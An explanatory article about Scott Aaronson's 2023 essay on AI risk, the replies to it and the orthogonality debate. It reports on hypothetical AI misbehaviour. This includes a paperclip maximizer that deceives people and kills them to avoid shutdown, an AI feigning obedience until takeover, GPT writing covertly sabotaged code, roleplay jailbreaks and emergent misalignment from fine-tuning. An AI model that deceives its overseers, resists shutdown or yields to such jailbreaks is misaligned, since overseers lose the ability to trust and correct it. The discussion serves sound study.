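# Scott Aaronson's "Why am I not terrified of AI?" and the replies to it

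## The post, the people and the events of spring 2023

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published the essay *Why am I not terrified of AI?* on his blog, Shtetl-Optimized, on 6 March 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known writer on the dangers of AI, was nearly certain that advanced AI would kill everyone, and Aaronson wrote the essay to explain why he did not share that near-certainty. Yudkowsky replied in the comments, and other writers continued the argument on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, and on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

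Aaronson saw no reason why machines could not become far more intelligent than people. He opened the essay by complaining about academics who kept announcing what AI would never do, and at the time he was working on AI safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. But he disputed the argument that such machines would therefore cause human extinction, particularly its assumption that a mind could learn almost everything without ever adopting better goals.

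### The people

Aaronson holds a chair in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, according to The Trajectory's *Scott Aaronson*, a podcast interview. His field is quantum complexity theory, the study of which problems quantum computers can and cannot solve efficiently. In March 2023 he was partway through a year's leave at OpenAI, where he worked on the theoretical foundations of AI safety.

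In an April 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he described how this came about. OpenAI approached him in the spring of 2022, after people there had read his blog. He asked why they would want him. He had studied AI for a year or two in graduate school, around 2000, but left it for quantum computing because he could not get clean mathematical statements that answered the questions he cared about. He took the job partly because OpenAI's language model GPT and its image generator DALL·E had astonished him, and partly because he thought safety research had changed. In his account, a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, because researchers need something outside their own heads that can show them they are wrong. For decades quantum computing had the theory with almost no experiments, while deep learning had the data with hardly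 any theory. Research on the dangers of very advanced AI had neither, and much of it had struck him as close to theology, a word he said he did not mean as an insult. In his view, that changed once people could test real language models and learn from the results.

At OpenAI he worked mainly on watermarking. His scheme hides a statistical signal in a model's choice of words, which software can later use to recognise the text as machine-made. Aaronson explained in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023 that the scheme need not make the writing worse. OpenAI had not deployed it at that point. He was also thinking about cryptographic backdoors, which are secret triggers that would let a model's makers override its behaviour.

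Yudkowsky came to the subject much earlier. When TIME magazine published his op-ed *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), its editors described him as an American decision theorist who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers or humanity want. They added that many people regard him as a founder of the field. From about 2006 he wrote a long series of essays on reasoning and AI, first on a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson and then on LessWrong. Readers of those essays and related blogs became the community known as the rationalists, many of whom worry about AI risk.

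Aaronson had known the rationalist community almost from its beginning. He started blogging in 2005, and many of his readers also read Yudkowsky. For years he neither endorsed nor dismissed the community's view of AI. By 2023 he thought that he and Yudkowsky had traded places. Yudkowsky had spent decades urging every capable person to work on alignment while Aaronson kept his distance. Then Yudkowsky concluded that the field had failed and that humanity was very likely doomed, just as Aaronson decided that the work was getting interesting. Filan objected that Yudkowsky still wanted people to try. Aaronson agreed, and said that by Yudkowsky's reckoning, even raising the chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002% would be worth the effort. But he doubted that most people could keep working after hearing such a bleak forecast.

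The two men argued as acquaintances with some respect for each other. In *Should GPT exist?* Aaronson gave Yudkowsky and the other rationalists "eternal credit" for making people take the extinction scenario seriously, and apologised for having sometimes been too dismissive of it himself. He also did not see himself as Yudkowsky's counterpart. In *Quips are what I've got* (2023), posted on 1 April, he wrote that he had no belief system for settling such large questions, and that he could offer mostly jokes, metaphors and an eye for contradictions. He was too modest about the March essay, which makes a definite argument, but his description does fit how he writes, and some of the replies to him depend on whether a given line is an argument or a metaphor.

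The third main participant is Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under that pen name and whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, is widely read among the rationalists. He takes the danger more seriously than Aaronson does but is much less certain of it than Yudkowsky is.

### The ideas they argued about

Yudkowsky fears superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program doesn't qualify, because it beats every human player but can do nothing else. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, speaking on the podcast Clearer Thinking, described a superintelligence as better than all humans at chess, driving, science and everything else at once. No such system existed in March 2023. Aaronson makes the usual comparison, that a superintelligence might be to humans as humans are to orangutans, whose survival now depends largely on what people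 decide to do.

Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on what the superintelligence wants. According to the orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, so movement along one involves no movement along the other. In its basic form, the thesis is only that nothing in the nature of intelligence rules out a very intelligent AI with a pointless or cruel goal, not that such an AI is likely. Aaronson accepts this but rejects a stronger version about the AIs that people will build in practice.

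The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. A reader named Doug S. gave the usual version in a May 2023 comment on Aaronson's post *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*. The machine doesn't hate anyone, but it gets rid of human beings because they might switch it off, which would stop it from making paperclips, and because their blood contains iron that it could use to make more. Doug S. called the example deliberately silly. Nobody needs persuading that a machine with a murderous goal would be dangerous, so the thought experiment is meant to show that a harmless-sounding goal can be just as dangerous when something powerful enough pursues it and cares about nothing else.

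A machine could end up with such a goal even if nobody would choose to give it one, because the makers of a modern AI do not write its goals directly. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they wish on the cases they try. In a July 2023 discussion that Aaronson (2023) posted on his blog, Yudkowsky described the result as "giant inscrutable matrices of floating point numbers". If nobody can interpret the numbers, nobody can check directly what goals the system has. This is the main reason alignment requires research and not just careful wording.

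People in these debates often summarize their views as p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists figures from 2% for Aaronson to above 90% for Yudkowsky, with Alexander's own at about 33%. These figures are only roughly comparable, because they refer to different events and dates.

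### What prompted the post

In the week before he wrote the essay, Aaronson visited the San Francisco Bay Area, where many rationalists live. His friends there kept asking why he was not more frightened. They often also asked the harder question of how he could defend OpenAI's existence at all. OpenAI had teamed up with Microsoft, which was putting GPT into its Bing search engine. His friends believed this had provoked Google into a race to build more powerful systems, and they feared the race would use up whatever time remained for solving alignment.

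Aaronson replied that his own job was to make OpenAI's products safer, and asked whether they would prefer that he stop or work on something else. They said they were glad he was doing it and wanted him to continue, and only wondered why he did not seem "more sad and defeated" as he did it.

Asking Aaronson why he was not terrified was odd, since the question concerned his mood rather than his work. It makes more sense from someone who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, because that person may suspect that a cheerful safety researcher has not followed the argument to its end. Aaronson answered the question as it was asked. He first gave what he called an emotional answer, about his childhood and people who fear cleverness in others, and then discussed the orthogonality thesis.

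Two weeks earlier, in *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson had described his "Faust parameter", the highest risk of existential catastrophe he would accept in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said it might be as high as 0.02. Some readers confused this with his p(doom), which is how likely he thought such a catastrophe was. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long commentaries on AI, asked him why he put the probability at only 2%, and Aaronson used the last part of the new post to explain his view of the probability.

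In the post, Aaronson calls Yudkowsky's position "Orthodox" and its outlook "AI doomerism". He borrowed the first label half-jokingly from Judaism, and used "Reform" for his own approach to alignment. The second is more widely used, and people on several sides now call someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity an "AI doomer", though not everyone given the label likes it.

### The order of events

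The post belongs to a few crowded months, and later accounts can easily run its parts together. All the dates below are in 2023.

- 22 February: Aaronson published *Should GPT exist?*. The new chat mode of Bing, which had the internal codename "Sydney", had just told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him, and people were writing to Aaronson to say that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were gambling with humanity's future. He argued against shutting the models down, at least for the time being.
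- 6 March: Aaronson published *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. He mentions in it that Jews would be celebrating Purim that night, which fits the date on the post, since the festival began that evening.
- 13 March: Alexander published his essay on p(doom).
- 14 March: OpenAI released GPT-4. Aaronson reported one measure of the improvement a week later. The economist Bryan Caplan had given ChatGPT a D on his midterm examination and bet that no AI would get A's on his exams before 2029; about three months after that, GPT-4 earned an A on the same paper.
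- 29 March: The six-month letter became public. It is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an appeal to AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky's op-ed appeared in TIME the same day. He had not signed the letter, because he thought it asked for too little.
- 30 March: Aaronson replied to the letter on his blog, with some remarks on the op-ed. He did not sign, and put four questions to those who had.
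- April: Filan released his interview with Aaronson.
- 8 May: Yudkowsky appeared on the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, in EconTalk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023).

The Future of Life Institute dates the letter 22 March on its page, but Yudkowsky wrote on 29 March that it had come out that day. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the day he signed. By the time Business Insider covered the op-ed, the letter had 1,125 signatures, including Elon Musk's and Steve Wozniak's. The count later passed 31,000.

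Aaronson's post therefore came 23 days before the op-ed and did not respond to the measures Yudkowsky proposed in TIME. Aaronson was answering both a position that Yudkowsky had set out over many years and the friends who had put it to him in person. When he wrote in early March that AI research should go ahead with extreme caution, he was not rejecting the six-month pause, because nobody had yet published that proposal. He gave his views on the op-ed and the pause in his post of 30 March, where he said he could imagine coming to support a pause and that a single major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to persuade him.

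GPT-4 also came out between the two posts. In the first post, Aaronson asked what ChatGPT's goal was, and the system he was asking about was weaker than the one that alarmed the letter's signatories three weeks later.

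## Aaronson's case

### The emotional answer

Aaronson explains why the case for doom repels him before he discusses how an AI would behave. He restates the case in words meant for a medieval peasant. In this version, an alien entity may soon be far more intelligent than people, and it might plot to kill them all. Any friendliness so far proves nothing, because the entity may be waiting for the right moment. Unless people can shackle it completely, they should destroy it first.

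He writes that the argument, put this way, resembles what school bullies think of clever children. He finds the same attitude in administrators who hold gifted pupils back, in Mao Zedong and Pol Pot, who sent intellectuals to work in the fields, and in antisemites from the biblical Haman to the Nazis. Opposing it has been the main theme of his life. His parents told him they had children to deny Hitler what he wanted. As a boy he fought schools that made him learn mathematics at everyone else's pace, and other children bullied him, until he dropped out of high school and started college at 15. When he later met people who surpassed him, he resolved to befriend them and learn from them, because his morality required it. Now, he writes, his friends want him to fear a mind "solely because it's alien and because it's so smart", though it has harmed nobody.

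Aaronson knows that the comparison is loose. He says Yudkowsky could easily list at least 30 differences, starting with the size of the gap. Compared with a superintelligence, the mathematician Évariste Galois was hardly smarter than the average bully. Aaronson offers the comparison only as an emotional answer to an emotional question, and some readers felt the same way. A commenter called danx0r saw tribalism in the belief that humans deserve to rule machines that will soon surpass them. Another, Michael M, found it creepy to make a mind that exceeds its makers in every way and keep it forever in the position of a child.

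The comparison has most force where the peasant's version gives no weight to good behaviour. People who have suffered from prejudice know that kind of suspicion well, since nothing they do can clear them. But readers already know that the bully is wrong about the clever child and the Nazi about the Jews. Nobody knows whether fear of a superintelligence is also mistaken, so the comparison assumes the innocence that is in dispute. An alien and clever mind is only part of what Yudkowsky fears. The peasant's version also omits his reason for discounting good behaviour, which is that engineers can train a system to act well without being able to check its goals.

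Many people who fear superintelligence don't want to mistreat one; they would prefer that nobody built it. A commenter named dankane compared this to deciding not to have children because you are unsure how they will turn out, which is very different from bullying a nerd to keep him from gaining power. Aaronson accepted the point, but preventing nerds from existing still seemed bad to him, though less bad than killing them. He added that the Nazis would have been evil even if they had only sterilized Jews. dankane replied that sterilization is wrong because it takes away other people's freedom to have children, whereas a couple who choose not to have children don't wrong the children they might have had.

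Aaronson did not answer that reply directly. But when a commenter named fred brought up abortion, Aaronson said he wholeheartedly endorsed the right of every person and every company to refrain from creating a superintelligence. fred objected that refraining from making something differs from making it and then asking whether to terminate it. Aaronson jokingly extended the right to people who have written the code but not yet run it. His concession is smaller than it may seem, because OpenAI and its rivals were already free to refrain. Aaronson's friends in the Bay Area were upset that the companies had chosen to go ahead, and a right to refrain doesn't let anyone else stop them. A ban would be more like his sterilization example, since some people would be preventing others from creating something. dankane could still answer that the freedom to have children has never included a freedom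 to endanger everyone else.

Anthony Sinclair, another commenter, objected to the whole framing. He accused the rationalists of "Nerd Identity politics" and said that people who were bullied at school can still feel like victims after they have acquired billions of dollars and power over other people's lives. Aaronson asked whether he would tell the survivors of other childhood abuse to get over it. That was a fair reply to the comment's tone, but it didn't address the difference in power between a bullied child and a company deciding whether to build a superintelligence.

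Aaronson acknowledged limits on what the comparison could prove. When Yudkowsky complained in the comments that all the evidence in the essay came from human beings, Aaronson agreed. He said he was only introspecting and blogging, and he doubted that anyone could learn much about future AIs that way. He was therefore more likely to write about his emotional reactions to AI than about AI itself. The comparison works as an account of those reactions, and it explains why he did not seem "sad and defeated" to his friends. But someone could share all his feelings and still expect an AI to kill everyone, because the comparison gives no information about how an AI will behave.

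### A tool or an individual

Aaronson finds it entirely plausible that AI will transform civilization but still consist of tools that can no more plot against people than Windows 11 can. AI safety work would then matter in the way aviation safety and nuclear safety do. If people instead face a desperate war against an alien, he says he does not yet know whether he is on the humans' side, the alien's, both or neither, and that he would at least like to hear the alien's side of the story.

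When a reader named Adam Treat remarked that Aaronson now seemed to regard AI as an individual, Aaronson explained that he was answering people who think near-term safety research is a fig leaf. If AI stays a tool, he said, alignment is a technical problem that researchers can make progress on with methods such as backdoors and interpretability (the study of what the numbers inside a model do). If people can no longer avoid thinking of AIs as individuals, alignment becomes more of a philosophical problem, and his reflections on bullies become relevant. He told another reader that he could not dismiss the catastrophe because he was not 99% sure it wouldn't happen in his lifetime or his children's. He concluded that safety researchers would do well to concentrate on fairly near-term harms.

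That conclusion follows easily if AI remains a tool. It follows less easily if AI becomes an individual, because not knowing whether to side with it seems like a reason to wait before creating it. Aaronson gave a separate argument for near-term work in his interview with Filan (2023). If a continuous line runs from GPT to an AI that could end humanity, there should also be a path from making GPT safer to making that AI safer. If no such line exists, there may be less to worry about. In Aaronson's *Will AI Destroy Us?*, the transcript of their July 2023 roundtable, Yudkowsky rejected this approach, arguing that researchers had turned to small problems because they could not solve the large ones, and that the small solutions would not scale. At the same roundtable, Aaronson was agnostic about what an AI of 2043 would want. He thought it was worth considering that it might want to replace humanity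 with something better, keep people as pets or go on helping them.

Aaronson told Filan that he would feel better if AI systems grew more powerful and were still clearly tools. He would be more scared the first time an AI deceived people for its own purposes, copied itself across the internet and covered its tracks. The language models of early 2023 seemed to him to be playing parts. Filan had got a chatbot to write a speech for a New Zealand defence minister who was secretly an Australian spy, and Aaronson said the model had no actual desire for Australia to win. But he expected people to want models that could send emails and run errands, and he was somewhat worried that deceit would then have real effects.

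Aaronson's division leaves out a machine that pursues its own goals but has no feelings or interests that anyone needs to respect. Such a machine would be neither a tool like Windows 11 nor an individual with its own side of the story, but it could be just as deadly as an individual. A commenter named Ron pointed out that microbes have probably caused a mass extinction without any intelligence or will. He was asking why people fear intelligence in particular, but his example also counts against Aaronson's division, because microbes are neither tools nor individuals whose side anyone would consider taking.

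### Deferring to a perfect intelligence

A commenter called hnau challenged Aaronson's neutrality, asking why an intelligence that understood everything and needed nothing from us would be even slightly compatible with any human's values. Aaronson asked in reply whether, if such an intelligence concluded that he should not exist, he should also want not to exist, or at least want to want it. hnau rejected this, saying that if the universe did not care about hnau, so much the worse for the universe, and that a person willing to collaborate in his own annihilation was starting from different premises.

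Aaronson thought that hnau had switched questions. He replied that perhaps nobody has an ultimate reason to exist, but nobody has a reason not to exist either, and a superintelligence could agree with both statements. He had imagined a superintelligence that understood everything and judged that he positively should not exist. Anyone who called that judgement mistaken would be denying that the superintelligence understood everything. He did not think this meant that the Jews who fought in the Warsaw ghetto were rebelling against reason, because the Nazis' judgement of them was as far from rational as a judgement can be.

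His logic holds if there are facts about who ought to exist and a perfect intelligence would know them. But an AI could kill people without consulting any such facts. Another commenter, TGGP, observed that it might have a use for their atoms, much as humans, without malice, have driven species to extinction by destroying their habitats. Such an AI would not have judged who ought to exist, so its victims would have no judgement to defer to. Aaronson was not advocating human extinction, and when a reader asked whether he agreed with posthumanism, he said he preferred to order his beliefs "a la carte".

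Yudkowsky once went further than Aaronson. A commenter named Jordan quoted him as writing in 1998 that "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them". The quotation is genuine and comes from a debate about the singularity that Hanson organized and describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The singularity is the writer Vernor Vinge's term for the point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones and the future becomes very hard to predict. In his contribution, Yudkowsky declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, although he did not know whether it would upgrade human beings or take them apart for their atoms.

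Yudkowsky defended this view in much the same way that Aaronson later answered hnau. He argued that superintelligences would be better than people at working out what is good, so anyone they exterminated would agree with the decision if raised to their level. He acknowledged that this assumed moral questions have true answers, and that if they don't, he might be "suicidally wrong". By 2023 he no longer expected intelligence to bring goodness. His change of mind does not refute Aaronson, but Aaronson was arguing with someone who had once held a bolder version of the same hope.

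### The Pretty Large Angle Thesis

Aaronson's argument about AI itself rests on a more modest form of that hope. He claims that learning tends to improve what a mind wants, though not that a superintelligence would be good. He calls this the Pretty Large Angle Thesis, as a correction to orthogonality. Under this thesis, a mind can be intelligent without having good goals, but the two are somewhat correlated, and separating them takes effort.

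The name extends the geometrical metaphor. If two lines meet at slightly less than a right angle, movement along one involves some movement along the other. Statisticians can express a correlation as the cosine of an angle, so 90 degrees means a correlation of zero and 80 degrees means about 0.17. Aaronson never specifies his angle, but "pretty large" suggests a weak but real link.

His example is a person with an IQ of 180 who has mastered philosophy, literature and science but now cares mostly about orgasms or heroin. Such people exist, he says, but something usually had to separate their intelligence from their goals. He told Yudkowsky in the comments that he expects the minds people are likely or able to design to resemble GPT, learning about the world and about what they ought to do in it "as part of the same package". This is the closest he comes to describing a mechanism. A programmer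 can write any goal by hand, but if a system learns its goals from the same material as its facts, the two may be harder to separate.

Aaronson also argues that someone who accepts the practical version of the orthogonality thesis cannot regard knowledge as a means of moral improvement. On that view, knowledge would help those who already share your values, and you would do better to keep everyone else ignorant. Aaronson rejects this version of the thesis because he believes knowledge does improve people morally. He admits that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan, who helped Pakistan build its atomic bomb, had never learned how. But he thinks that, on the whole, education has changed what people want as well as what they can do, and he credits it with widening human sympathy and helping to bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

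Aaronson seems to have narrowed this argument after publishing it. An early commenter, Joshua Zelinsky, quoted him as writing that believers in the orthogonality thesis could not regard knowledge as good in itself. Another commenter, dankane, objected that something can be good in itself and still do harm in the wrong hands, and Aaronson agreed. The essay now mentions only moral betterment, and only the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. Aaronson added in the comments that, in his experience, kindliness does not correlate with intelligence or education. The ability to make morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations does correlate with both, although neither guarantees it. His argument is therefore more about moral judgement than warmth, and his critics doubt that even this correlation carries over from humans to machines.

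Aaronson's best argument is about the paperclip maximizer. In Yudkowsky's account, the machine would have to understand human moral philosophy better than any philosopher does, so that it could deceive people. It would know every argument against turning them into paperclips, and could presumably make those arguments more persuasively than its victims. Yet it would never use this knowledge to question its own goal. Aaronson grants that this is possible but denies that it is "trivial". The scenario requires both great skill with moral reasons and complete indifference to them. He has shown that anyone who expects this combination by default needs to explain how it comes about, though he has not shown that the machine would change its mind.

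Aaronson then calls the Second World War a civilization-sized test of the orthogonality thesis. Some Nazis had doctorates and professorships, but he considers most of them second-raters who resented better colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. The Allies had the refugee Leo Szilard, John von Neumann, Alan Turing and Richard Feynman, as well as the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper. In Aaronson's reading, the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted more intelligent and thoughtful people. He calls this perhaps his best reason for optimism. Several readers disputed his account of the war. Even if he is right about it, his argument explains how societies recruit talent, which a single machine does not need to do.

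### A machine without a single goal

Aaronson anticipates the reply that these human comparisons are irrelevant to an AI programmed to maximize paperclips. He answers by asking what ChatGPT's goal is. It could be described as being friendly, helpful and inoffensive, or as predicting the next token (a fragment of text) with as little error as possible. Both descriptions have some merit, and perhaps neither is right. He adds that most people don't pursue one goal to the exclusion of everything else either. Future AIs might have partial goals, goals that change, or goals that differ depending on how one describes the system. If one of these goals were the pursuit and application of wisdom, Aaronson is "just enough of a moral realist" to think that it would rule out harvesting people's blood for iron.

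The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed in one of the first comments. He saw no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to be devoted to a single goal, since even the much weaker systems of 2023 were not. He added that if AIs stuck to maximizing whatever objective their makers gave them, reducing the risk would not be such a problem.

Barak also doubted that an AI could pretend to be obedient until the moment it took over. More than a decade after neural networks transformed image recognition, he argued, they still sometimes mislabelled pictures in embarrassing ways, which was one reason self-driving cars had taken so long to arrive. If AIs could not perform simple tasks perfectly after engineers had trained them on huge amounts of data, they would not deceive perfectly either. A rough calculation supports him, since an AI that hid its intentions on 99.9% of occasions would have about a 63%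 chance of slipping at least once in a thousand, if each occasion were independent. But a slip protects people only if somebody notices it, understands it and acts on it, and a deceiver may need to succeed only on the few occasions that matter.

Aaronson told Filan that he expected deception to develop gradually, like language models' other abilities. Someone had asked GPT to write a sorting program that treated the number five differently from every other number, in a way that a person inspecting the code would not notice. GPT produced code containing a condition called "not five", which was true when the number was five. Aaronson judged GPT to be about as good at deceit as a preschooler. He expected AIs that lied badly, then AIs that fooled some people, long before one could fool everybody, and researchers could learn from each stage. But he said that if AIs went abruptly from being like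 GPT to secretly plotting against humanity, he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that people were doomed.

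## Does intelligence improve goals? The replies and the evidence since

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the Pretty Large Angle Thesis in the comments under Aaronson's post. He did not dispute that learning can improve people, but suggested that education may draw them towards the same values because they start out so similar. Human beings, he wrote, share most of their emotions and desires, tend to examine themselves from similar angles, and in recent times also share a good deal of culture. An AI might start out entirely different, and greater intelligence could then change its motives without bringing them any closer to human ones.

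In his view, a paperclip maximizer also examines its own goal and then keeps it, contrary to the picture of one that never reflects. Reflection has several "fixpoints", which are states that further reflection leaves unchanged, and the one a mind reaches depends on where it began.

Suppose an agent that values only paperclips considers rewriting itself to value kindness. To use invented numbers, it predicts 1,000,000 paperclips if it keeps its present goal and 10,000 if it becomes kind. Its only standard for comparing these futures is the number of paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Now suppose a kind agent considers becoming a paperclip maximizer. It expects to help 1,000 people if it stays as it is and nobody if it changes, so it stays kind. Both agents reflected and reasoned correctly, but they ended with opposite goals because they judged the change by the goals they already had.

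The example works because each agent knows exactly what it values and judges everything by that. Suppose instead that an agent wants to do whatever is most worth doing, and makes paperclips because it is 90% sure that nothing is worth more. A good argument for kindness would then give it evidence about what is most worth doing, and might change what it does. People are often like this, and Aaronson's hope requires AIs to be at least a little like this too.

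Aaronson replied that he accepted the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which minds are possible and disputed only which minds people are likely to build. He let Yudkowsky decide whether to call this a rejection of a strong form of the thesis or to give the rejected claim a new name. He thought their deeper disagreement was over method, since he trusted introspection about future AIs far less than Yudkowsky did.

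The commenter dankane asked why, if introspection is such a poor guide, Aaronson's had made him confident that AIs would acquire humanlike values that nobody had explicitly programmed into them. Human analogies might make that plausible, dankane argued, but hardly probable. Aaronson replied that he was far from confident. His analogies had only lowered his probability that AI would destroy the world until he could no longer say how it compared with the probability that AI would save it. To this, dankane objected that a low estimate of the danger is itself a confident claim. I​n my judgment dankane had the better argument, because doubts about armchair reasoning count against a confidently low estimate as well as against Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

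Yudkowsky discussed the post again two months later on EconTalk, for about eight minutes near the end of a 78-minute episode. A reader named Ted, who gave Aaronson the timestamps, thought Yudkowsky had not summarized the argument quite fairly, but said this was perhaps understandable in the time available.

### The evidence from people

Other commenters on Aaronson's post explained why learning might improve humans in particular. Joshua Zelinsky thought it probably did, because the typical human brain is set up so that knowledge moves people towards values most of us would call good, though that would be a fact about only one type of brain. Another commenter, Quill, added that people have custom, religion and law to help them live together safely, and an AI might have none of these.

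Jisk guessed that all humans share about 80% of their values, or 95% leaving out psychopaths, so Hitler, Bertrand Russell and Socrates differed only in the last 5%. Jisk thought an AI might share 20%, since almost any agent wants security and an understanding of its surroundings, and that training on human feedback might add another 20%. Jisk concluded that the remaining gap would be five times the largest there has ever been between two humans. The figures are made up and the multiplication is wrong (a gap of 60% is twelve times 5%), but a correlation found among very similar minds may still not hold among very different ones.

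Several readers gave examples of brilliant people who did terrible things. Tom Bouely named Fritz Haber, the German chemist who turned chlorine into a weapon in the First World War, and Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who made major contributions to statistics and campaigned for eugenics. He also mentioned talented professors who exploit their graduate students. Aaronson answered that the Nazis had scientists who built horrific weapons, but "the good guys had better scientists who built better weapons". This didn't address Bouely's question of whether talent makes people good. Still, such examples are only limited evidence against Aaronson's view, because he claimed only a weak correlation, which allows for many exceptions.

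Commenters raised stronger objections to his reading of the Second World War. One named Noah pointed out that the Red Army did by far the most fighting against Germany, for a government that had purged its own intellectuals. The Soviet contribution is hard to explain if the more moral side won because it attracted the more thoughtful people. TGGP thought the smaller side had simply lost, as it usually does, and noted that the First World War had ended in much the same way without Nazis. Another reader recalled that John von Neumann, one of the scientists on Aaronson's list of Allied talent, had favoured a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

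A reader called Lattice accepted for the sake of argument that intelligent people tend to be more moral. If so, the world has had some protection, because the people most able to do harm have been somewhat less inclined to do it. Lattice argued that AI tools would remove this protection by giving anyone the abilities of a clever person without the scruples that usually come with them, and foresaw "a billion racist Shakespeares" well before any superintelligence. This danger comes from people using AI, which Aaronson also said was his main worry for the near future.

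### Possible minds and likely ones

Aaronson's optimism rested partly on moral realism, the view that some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A month after his post, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) built a full argument on that premise. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* opens with a quotation from Aaronson's post and argues that if some things really are worth pursuing, a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover this, as it would discover mathematical truths, and would then pursue those things if it were fully rational.

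The main example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. He has made no error of fact and is getting what he prefers, yet most people feel that his preference is irrational and that he would lose it if he thought clearly. Bentham's Bulldog thought a goal of making paperclips was irrational in the same way. The blogger put the chance that moral realism is true at about 85%, but was only about evenly divided on the orthogonality thesis, because the argument has other steps that might fail.

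Readers concentrated on one of those steps, objecting that an AI might learn which moral norms are true and still not care about following them. Psychopaths can often explain what others expect of them, and they comply when it suits them. A child who learns that stealing hurts people may stop stealing, but only because the child already minds hurting people. One reader pointed out that moral truths might exist without having any power to motivate, so the argument needs to show both that they exist and that they motivate. Bentham's Bulldog agreed and claimed to have defended both premises. In a comment on Aaronson's post, RobertW had raised a related problem. An AI able to master human ethics could also invent and master any number of other value systems, so why would it adopt the human ones? A moral realist can answer that the AI would adopt the true one, but someone who is unsure about moral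 realism can't rely on that answer.

Readers also complained that Aaronson had attacked a stronger thesis than anyone holds. The basic version of the thesis allows intelligence and good goals to go together in a particular system. One reader thought they clearly did, to some extent, in GPT-4, which learned from human writing.

Everyone in the dispute accepts that a mind could combine great intelligence with a pointless or cruel goal. They disagree about whether the training that companies actually use will tend to produce such minds, and about whether a mind with a bad goal would correct it on reflection. The readers who complained were right about the definition of the orthogonality thesis. But the mere possibility of a paperclip maximizer doesn't make everyone's death probable without a further claim about training, so Aaronson was still attacking something that Yudkowsky's forecast needs.

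A commenter named Christopher pointed out that people first stated the orthogonality thesis when AI mostly meant programs that search through possible moves. The thesis is nearly a theorem for those programs, since the chess program Stockfish will never become moral however well it plays. For machines that learn, he thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if training rewarded what is right, unless someone had designed it to. ChatGPT's answers favor morality, in his view, because its makers trained it that way. Aaronson could accept most of that. He was betting that the human record, which AIs learn from anyway, would supply the moral training.

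In the July 2023 roundtable that Aaronson posted, Yudkowsky explained why he expected the bet to fail. Natural selection favoured only reproductive success, but the humans it produced want many things that merely went along with reproductive success in the past. Training could likewise leave an AI with wants that matched its makers' wishes only in the situations it was trained on. A commenter named Darian had earlier drawn a different lesson from the same history. Darian argued that humans can choose celibacy, so their intelligence has evidently carried them away from the goal that evolution set, and goals can't be independent of intelligence. The two readings are compatible, because human goals did change as intelligence grew, but the change was hardly an improvement by the standard of reproductive success.

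At the roundtable, Aaronson described how OpenAI had turned its base model into ChatGPT. Hundreds of contractors rated tens of thousands of the model's outputs as helpful, offensive or dangerous, and engineers used the ratings to adjust it. He thought this gave the system at least "a semblance of morality". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a fig leaf. Aaronson replied that how well a system behaves outside the range of its training is one of the great open problems in machine learning. Marcus agreed, and later pointed out that people could still jailbreak the model, or get round its rules, by rephrasing a request. For example, it refused to explain how to build a bomb, but might help if asked for a realistic play in which a character builds one.

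Yudkowsky attributed jailbreaks to the systems' stupidity and expected later systems to know exactly what their operators wanted, so his case didn't rest on jailbreaks. He had never claimed that training couldn't produce a semblance of morality, since what makes a person press thumbs-up is a factual question that any clever enough system can answer. For him the question was whether the system would care, and his default prediction was "obviously not". He asked whether an AI rewarded for giving the answers its operators want would also do what they want when they can't see what it is doing.

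A well-behaved chatbot is poor evidence for either Aaronson or Yudkowsky, because both expected chatbots to behave well. A useful experiment has to either change one part of a model's values and see what happens to the rest, or put the model in a situation where caring about people and pleasing the grader require different actions, and researchers have since done both.

### Emergent misalignment

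In 2025 Betley and colleagues took trained language models and fine-tuned them (trained them a little further) on a narrow set of examples, all of them computer code with security holes. Afterwards the models gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code, including questions about power and society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews this work and later experiments. Models misaligned in this way can still refuse a plainly harmful request, so the effect differs from a jailbreak.

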